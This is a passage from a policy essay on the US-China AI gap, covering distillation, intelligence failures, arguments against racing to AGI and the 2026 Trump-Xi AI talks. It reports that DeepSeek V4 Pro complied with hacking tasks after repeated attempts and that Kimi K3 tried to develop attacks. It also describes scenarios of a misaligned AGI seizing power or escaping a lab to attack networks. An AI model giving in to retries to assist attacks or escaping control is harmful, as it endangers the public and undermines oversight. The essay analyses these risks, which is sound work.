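Some organisations express the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), published in April, reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence announced a "record-low" gap of 6 per cent for June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent, also described as a record. Bloomberg Intelligence could call 6 per cent a record low after Stanford's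 figure of 2.7 per cent because the two organisations were measuring different things.

Percentages can also mislead when the scale has no natural zero. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 was 37 per cent below GPT-5.5. Adding 1,000 points to every score would have reduced the percentage gap to 20 per cent without any change in the models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin and Michael | Not explained | 6 to 12 months |
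| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese models and closed models, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Scores in June 2026 | 6 per cent |

A gap of four to nine months between released models would fit nearly all the estimates given in months. But CAISI compared only publicly available models, which leaves out Mythos Preview, possibly the best American model of the spring. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the real gap may be widening, because American companies are using their own AI to develop the next generation of models.

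### Copying by distillation

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

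The practice is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. American officials object to its scale and to the methods some companies use. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

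China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. Its spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

Anyone estimating the gap needs to know how much of China's progress depends on copying. A Chinese company that stays eight months behind by learning from American models might take much longer to make the same advances alone. The gap in months would then measure how fast the company can copy, and would be a poor guide to whether it could overtake American developers. The gap would also depend on American decisions about access, because a company cannot distil a model (train its own model on the other's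 outputs) without being able to use it.

Distillation may also make a student model look more capable than it is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student learns most about the kinds of questions its developers put to the teacher, so it may do well on familiar tests and worse on unusual ones. DeepSeek V4's results fit this pattern, with high scores in mathematics and low scores on private tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* similarly treats Kimi's weak hacking results as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. But a company that had never distilled another company's model could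 get the same results if it had trained heavily for popular tests or put little effort into its model's hacking skills.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each view suits its own side, since the American one implies that better security would restore the US lead and the Chinese one credits Chinese engineers.

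American companies have since made distillation harder. Anonymous sources told The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind schedule. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, the delay is some evidence that copying had contributed to Zhipu's progress.

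If the gap widens in 2027, analysts will struggle to tell how much of the change came from the safeguards and how much from a US rule that took effect on 19 November, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Better engineering may make up for some of the loss. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and said it performed as well as models around three or four times its size.

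### How DeepSeek surprised officials

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote in March 2026 that DeepSeek had "caught much of our national security community by surprise" the year before. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's model on several well-known tests, cost far less to use, and was free to download. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors doubted that AI companies would need so many expensive chips.

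DeepSeek had reported in December 2024 that the final training run for V3, the model on which R1 was built, cost about $5.6 million. Part of the shock came because many people mistook this for the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. The figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

There had also been public warnings. DeepSeek's low prices started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and the company put a preview of R1 online that November. An analyst who followed Chinese technology could have known that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model two months before R1's full release. This supports Hannas and Chang's complaint about the neglect of open sources, though the agencies may have had classified reports that the public and most officials never saw.

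A gap of about four months was within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, though at the short end. The surprise was that a little-known company with limited access to chips had come that close. A national estimate of the gap could not have predicted this, because it does not show which company is about to advance.

### What Senator Banks wanted to know

Banks made his remark in his letter to Hegseth about the AI Futures Steering Committee. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full text. He suggested six areas for the committee to study, which make a useful list of what outsiders still do not know.

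Banks first asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap, in both model performance and the total computing power used for training, and what information would make that estimate more precise. He also asked how well the government could predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release. The reports about GLM-5.5 suggest that some details leak. One source said it was designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But GLM-5.4 has 750 billion and supposedly performs like a much larger model, so analysts can't tell how good a model will be from its size alone.

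He asked who shapes the debate in China, and whether scientists and officials there think about AGI and superintelligence as Americans do. Surveys and speeches show some of what scientists think, but the private views of the officials who control the money are much harder to find out.

Banks then turned to recursive self-improvement, which he called "rapid capability amplification". He asked whether this could give one side an enduring lead, whether Chinese leaders are aiming for it, and how the United States would detect that they were close. The usual tests would give poor warning, because a laboratory could use such a system privately for months before releasing anything. An unexplained run of advances from one company might be an early sign, but a good research team or a successful theft could produce the same pattern.

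On security, he wanted to know how Chinese developers check their models for dangerous abilities and how their practices compare with those of American companies. Public tests provide part of the answer. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after a few more attempts, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. Neither result shows what the companies tested for before release or how well they protect their own secrets.

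Banks also asked how China might sabotage or manipulate American AI development, and what defences exist. Measuring the gap in months assumes that the leader can keep using what it has built. Tampering with an American model's training data, for example, might set its developer back months without improving any Chinese model.

In the last group of questions, Banks asked how likely the United States would be to detect China training or running advanced AI in secret data centres. He listed electricity, cooling, the movement of chips and the layout of buildings as possible signs, and asked how China might disguise them.

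Large AI clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much electricity as 120,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment, and someone has to make or smuggle the chips. It is harder to find out what a known data centre is used for. China has many large ones, and from above, one that trains a frontier model for the army may look the same as one that serves online shoppers.

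Chinese companies have also been using advanced American chips in other countries, which is why the November rule on overseas data centres exists. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have underestimated what those companies could train.

### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

In the late 1940s, American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. In the late 1950s it made the opposite mistake and greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. These cases are well known because the errors were large, so they do not show how often such estimates are wrong, but they are more useful for understanding how the analysts made their mistakes.

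The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A declassified National Intelligence Estimate from February 1960 projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, after new satellites had photographed many of the suspected sites, another estimate put the current number at 10 to 25, still well above the true number of four.

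The analysts based their estimates heavily on what Soviet industry could build. They could not see that Moscow had decided to deploy very few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. Someone who infers a Chinese AGI programme from China's money, engineers and power stations could make the same mistake. Self-interest may also have raised the figures, since the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength.

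The comparison between Soviet missiles and Chinese AI fails in some important ways. American testers can download Chinese models and run them, so the evidence on released models is much better than anything analysts had on Soviet missiles in 1960. It shows that the Chinese models are real and fairly close to the frontier. Secret models are harder to assess than Soviet missiles were, because a photograph of a data centre does not show which model is inside or how capable it is. Each early Soviet missile needed a large fixed launch site that a satellite could eventually find and count.

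The mistake about the atomic bomb is more worrying for people who believe that China is safely behind. On 20 September 1949, the CIA circulated a memorandum, now declassified, with the official joint estimate that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets had already tested one on 29 August, almost four years before the date analysts thought most likely. An American weather plane had picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, but scientists were still confirming what it meant when the memorandum went out.

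American officials had assumed that a shortage of uranium would delay the Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets were getting ore from East Germany and elsewhere, and had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Analysts now similarly treat a shortage of chips as the main limit on Chinese AI developers, who have found computing power abroad and learned from American models by distillation. An estimate that counts only the chips China can make or legally import could underestimate its progress in the same way.

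But the Soviets were copying a weapon that the Americans had already built and used, so they knew it would work. No AGI exists yet, so China would have nothing to copy if it built one first, and its record as a fast follower is of little use in estimating how long that would take.

The American government detected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test and knew within weeks that the Soviets had the bomb. AGI might leave no such trace. A Chinese laboratory could build a system that only some experts would call AGI, keep it private, and use it for months. American officials might then have to decide how to respond while still disagreeing about whether China had AGI.

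## Whether treating AI as a race adds to the danger

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is building AGI might build it as fast as possible, just in case. Some philosophers and political scientists think this would be a mistake even for the country that built AGI first. Haste leaves less time to make AI safe, and it may frighten a rival into a race it had not planned. Supporters of racing reply that China would gain if only the United States held back.

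Much of the disagreement is about whether China would pursue AGI at full speed whatever Americans did. If so, American restraint would achieve little. But if China would race mainly out of fear, an American crash programme could create the threat that Americans were worried about.

### Dangers for the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country is racing if it makes most of its decisions about advanced AI with the aim of reaching AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow developers elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept the main assumptions behind proposals like the USCC's, including that AGI would let its owner dominate the world and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They argue that racing would still be dangerous for the winner.

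They describe five catastrophes, each of which might kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AGI with the wrong goals could seize power, or its owners could use an obedient one to rule everyone else. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war. A series of AI-driven shocks could break down institutions faster than people could repair them. Or people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each of which did what its user wanted, until humans no longer controlled much.

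AI companies usually say they will solve alignment before they build anything too powerful. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of an AGI with the wrong goals. A country that won the race with a perfectly obedient AGI could still face an attack from the loser.

Racing could also make alignment harder to solve. A developer is safe as long as its models stay within the range of abilities it knows how to handle. Tests can indicate that the next model will fall outside that range, but that doesn't help if the developer feels unable to stop. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation before the next replaced it.

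Supporters of racing point out that better models give safety researchers better material and can do some of the research themselves. A race might also bring in enough money to make up for the lost time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to spend most of it on making models more capable. They add that AI cannot speed up some slow remedies, such as new laws and a settlement between Washington and Beijing.

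Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to the subject with the political scientist Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The three warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of AI altogether.

They argue that war is a risk partly because AI is hard to measure. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, so two rivals might both enter a crisis believing they were stronger. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

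Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to doubt that a country would attack to stop a rival's AI programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who dismissed it would also do little to keep it under control.

Loss of control is the hardest of the three risks to assess, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none. They think competition increases the danger because the least careful developer can determine how fast the others move. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns.

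### What holding back could cost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, that the United States should race partly for the sake of safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". On this view, an American who cares about safety should want the largest possible lead, because it leaves more time for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues reply that many things would have to go right for the plan to work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to pressure Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help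 a dictator at home.

The size of the American lead is another problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. Most published estimates put released Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. If safety work took a year, the United States could not finish it before China caught up unless China slowed down too.

If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, an American pause might slow them down, at least for a while, because they would have less to copy. Officials who think distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore worry less about a pause than those who credit Chinese engineers. But the officials who complain most about copying tend to be the ones who most want the United States to speed up.

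Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on the hardest case, in which a country is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They call such certainty unrealistic because a country's own behaviour affects what its rival does. That is a reasonable answer, but the USCC's commissioners were worried about a rival that would race regardless.

The two philosophers want agreements that each side can check and that penalize cheating, rather than for the United States to stop unilaterally. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties apart from economic sanctions, and that inspections might expose secrets. They also concede that a race may be hard to avoid without cooperation.

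Some measures would make sense even if the other side did nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods for the same reason. This would be harder with methods that also made a model more useful, because sharing them would help a competitor.

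### When firmness works and when it backfires

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why sensible people disagree about problems like this by comparing two accounts of how states end up at war.

In what he called the deterrence model, an ambitious state tests its rivals and pushes further when it finds them weak, so concessions encourage it and firmness can stop it. The standard example is Hitler after the Munich agreement of 1938.

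In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. Each side's weapons frighten the other into building more, and both become less secure. Historians have often described the years before 1914 this way. Firmness makes a spiral worse because the rival takes it as further proof of a threat.

Ambitious and frightened states may both build weapons, so observers cannot tell a state's motive from its weapons. Jervis also noticed that governments tend to assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. An American official might think Beijing knows the United States would never use AGI to overthrow the Communist Party. That official would see no defensive purpose in a Chinese AGI programme and would view it as aggression.

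But Chinese officials can read what Americans publish, including Aschenbrenner's essay and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Transformer's summary of Amodei's essay, allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior army equipped with AI. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably fear American AGI.

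In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis added that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI clearly meets the second condition, because the same model can find a software flaw for its owner to fix or for an attacker to use. Whether AI favours attackers is still disputed.

Jervis's contrast fits an American crash programme better than it fits export controls. A crash programme might deter China or frighten it, but would not directly stop it from building anything. Export controls take away some of the means of developing advanced AI, so they could leave Beijing less able to develop it even if they also made it more determined to.

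### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how much can depend on an estimate of the rival's intentions. Suppose the United States and China each choose once between racing and holding back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
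|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to hold back. Racing alone is worth a little less, since the winner still runs the risks of haste. If p is the probability that China races, the expected values for the United States are:

**holding back = 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p**

**racing = 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p**

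Racing is the better choice when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, that is, when p is above one-third. If American analysts put the chance that China will race at 25 per cent, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75. If they put it at 40 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6. An error of 15 percentage points, perhaps from a misleading translation or a few boastful speeches, is enough to reverse the policy.

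The error does little harm at first. If the true figure is 25 per cent, racing lowers the expected American payoff by only a quarter of a point. But Chinese analysts face the same choice, and once they see an American crash programme they will raise their own estimate well above one-third. China then races, and both countries get 2 instead of 4. The American analysts who said 40 per cent will probably conclude that their estimate was too low.

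Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner can dominate the loser. Racing is then better whether the other side holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so more accurate intelligence about Chinese intentions would not change the decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and end up worse off than if they had both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use tables like these and change the numbers as their argument develops. They warn that only the order of the outcomes matters, so the thresholds below are for comparison, not estimates.

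| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Racing is better when the chance that the rival races is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | above one-third |
| Example with a bigger prize | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | anything |
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum state it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | anything |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | anything |
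| After adding doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | above zero |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | above two-thirds |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum spend most of their paper on the dangers of a race and on doubts about domination. Yet even after their tables account for both, a country should still race if there is any chance that its rival will. Only the last change to the tables, which makes mutual restraint more valuable, gives a cautious country a good reason to hold back. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the United States and China can cooperate.

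They also mention, but leave out of the tables, the possibility that human extinction might be worse than living under a rival's domination. If both countries racing were worth −1 in the first example, the United States would do better to hold back even if it knew that China was racing. People can therefore support restraint by one side alone if they think a race would probably end in extinction, but usually not if they think the risk is small.

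Real governments can also change their minds. If each could quickly see that the other had started to race, and respond, neither could race alone for long. The realistic choice would then be between both holding back, worth 4, and both racing, worth 2, even if racing alone would have been worth 5. This is a strong reason to improve monitoring, though it assumes the rival could catch up after a late start.

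### How China has reacted to pressure

Chips provide the clearest evidence of a spiral. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Chinese commentators were expecting still tighter controls before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Asia Times (2026), they largely agreed that more restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

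Chinese buyers seem to have moved in that direction. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that the United States will license for sale to China. He thought this was because China was building up its own chip industry, which he described as "probably many years behind" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

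China already wanted its own chips before the controls, and the state had been investing heavily in semiconductors since 2014. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But a country would want secure supplies of chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as for AI. China's reaction shows that American pressure can speed up a Chinese national programme, but there is good evidence of this only for chips.

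If Bessent is right about the Chinese chip industry, the controls may also be working as intended. China could be more determined than before and still have less computing power than it would have had without them. The balance could change in the 2030s if Chinese chipmakers catch up, because the United States would then have lost its influence over a rival it helped to motivate.

American talk about AGI seems to have had a subtler effect. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai at the time. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

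This is one remark at one meeting, but it suggests how a spiral could work inside a government. A Chinese adviser who recommends caution can expect colleagues to ask why China should slow down when the Americans have announced that they will not. American supporters of regulation are asked why the United States should slow down if China will not.

There is no good evidence that American talk of a race has made China start an AGI programme. The USCC called for an American programme in November 2024, and two years later outside analysts had still not found a Chinese one that pooled computing power for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive gave his speech on superintelligence two months after the Action Plan came out, but he had called AGI the company's ultimate goal earlier that year.

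This is only a weak test of the warning about self-fulfilling prophecies, because Congress never funded the USCC's programme. Beijing may have noticed that it was only a recommendation. It could also see Washington allowing sales of the H200, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing either. Beijing might respond very differently if the United States actually launched a Manhattan Project for AI.

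### Trump, Xi and the AI talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The next opportunity for talks came when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start talks between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

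The details took until September 20, when Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover export controls on chips. Leaving them out made an agreement easier, but they were the issue that mattered most to China.

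Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American offer of talks as a sign of weakness, made because Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. Jervis's deterrence model describes this risk, that a rival will treat an attempt at reassurance as proof that pressure is working. But commentators do not make policy, and the Chinese government accepted the offer within a week.

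Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit as a whole, though some experts valued the new working groups.

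The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump had told the United Nations that week that American government documents would use "super intelligence" as the new name for artificial intelligence, so the title does not mean that the talks were only about machines more capable than people. Chinese analysts who read about superintelligence in an American document now face the same ambiguity as Americans who read about *tongyong* AI in a Chinese one.

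Some people in the American technology industry had recently called for slower AI development because they feared losing control of the technology. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera article, reports that Trump and Xi both rejected the idea. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, including the rules on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

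Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. The two governments may have understood the same conversation differently, or China may have preferred not to publish a commitment.

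If the military agreement is as broad as Bessent suggested, it goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither account explains how one country would check that the other was complying. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

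These talks are evidence that competition does not rule out all cooperation. The United States tightened its chip controls the week of the summit, yet Xi still called for closer coordination on AI. But neither side gave up much. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, an alert channel could help because Beijing could use it to explain that the escape was an accident. The channel would not show Washington how much computing power China was using to pursue AGI, or make it less tempting to race alone.

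The channel might prevent some misreadings, and shared testing methods might make a race slightly less dangerous. To change the values in the illustrative calculation more substantially, an agreement would have to limit what each side builds and let the other verify compliance. Neither government announced such an agreement.

### Who gains from the race story

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told the new president in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Transformer uses cases like this to argue that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation.

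Transformer's oldest example involving AGI is from 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If the account is accurate, the claim of a secret Chinese AGI programme was circulating in Washington seven years before the USCC's recommendation.

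Companies have also cited competition with China to argue against proposed laws. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its requests for more data centres and looser copyright rules. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI.

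In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that governments racing to lead in AI are giving up safety rules for three benefits they will not get. A lead in AI does not last long, because the technology spreads quickly. Removing rules does not reliably speed up innovation, since companies also need to know what they will be liable for. Weaker safeguards make a country less secure, because its enemies can misuse the same AI.

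Abiri's point about short leads is persuasive while Chinese developers are only months behind. Whether his point about innovation holds depends on the rule. A clear testing standard might help companies plan, but a long delay before every release would slow them down. A government could also reject his argument if it believed even a brief lead in AGI would be decisive.

The commercial motives are real, but they do not show that the story is false. The companies also disagree about how to win the race. Anthropic says the United States must beat China by restricting chip exports, whereas Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Aschenbrenner could have sincerely believed his prediction and also profited from it. He started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy,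 chips and data centres.

Critics and supporters of the race story have sometimes had the same funders. Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the organisations that shaped Biden's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

The officials answer that somebody will set the rules for AI, and that it should be the United States. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". After the Shenzhen meeting he added that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defined victory in commercial terms, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".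 Officials can hold this view of the race without believing that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

OpenAI similarly says that AI built on democratic principles must prevail over AI built by an authoritarian state, and Amodei warns that China could overtake the democracies economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Both claims are plausible reasons to care who leads, but they are weaker reasons to drop safety rules, because an American company that lost control of its AI would not be spreading democratic values.

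By September 2026 some people in the industry were asking to slow down, and the president refused. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that companies invented the race and officials merely believed them. Officials now have their own reasons to keep the idea of a race, including trade, military strength and national prestige, and would probably keep it even if the companies stopped lobbying for it.
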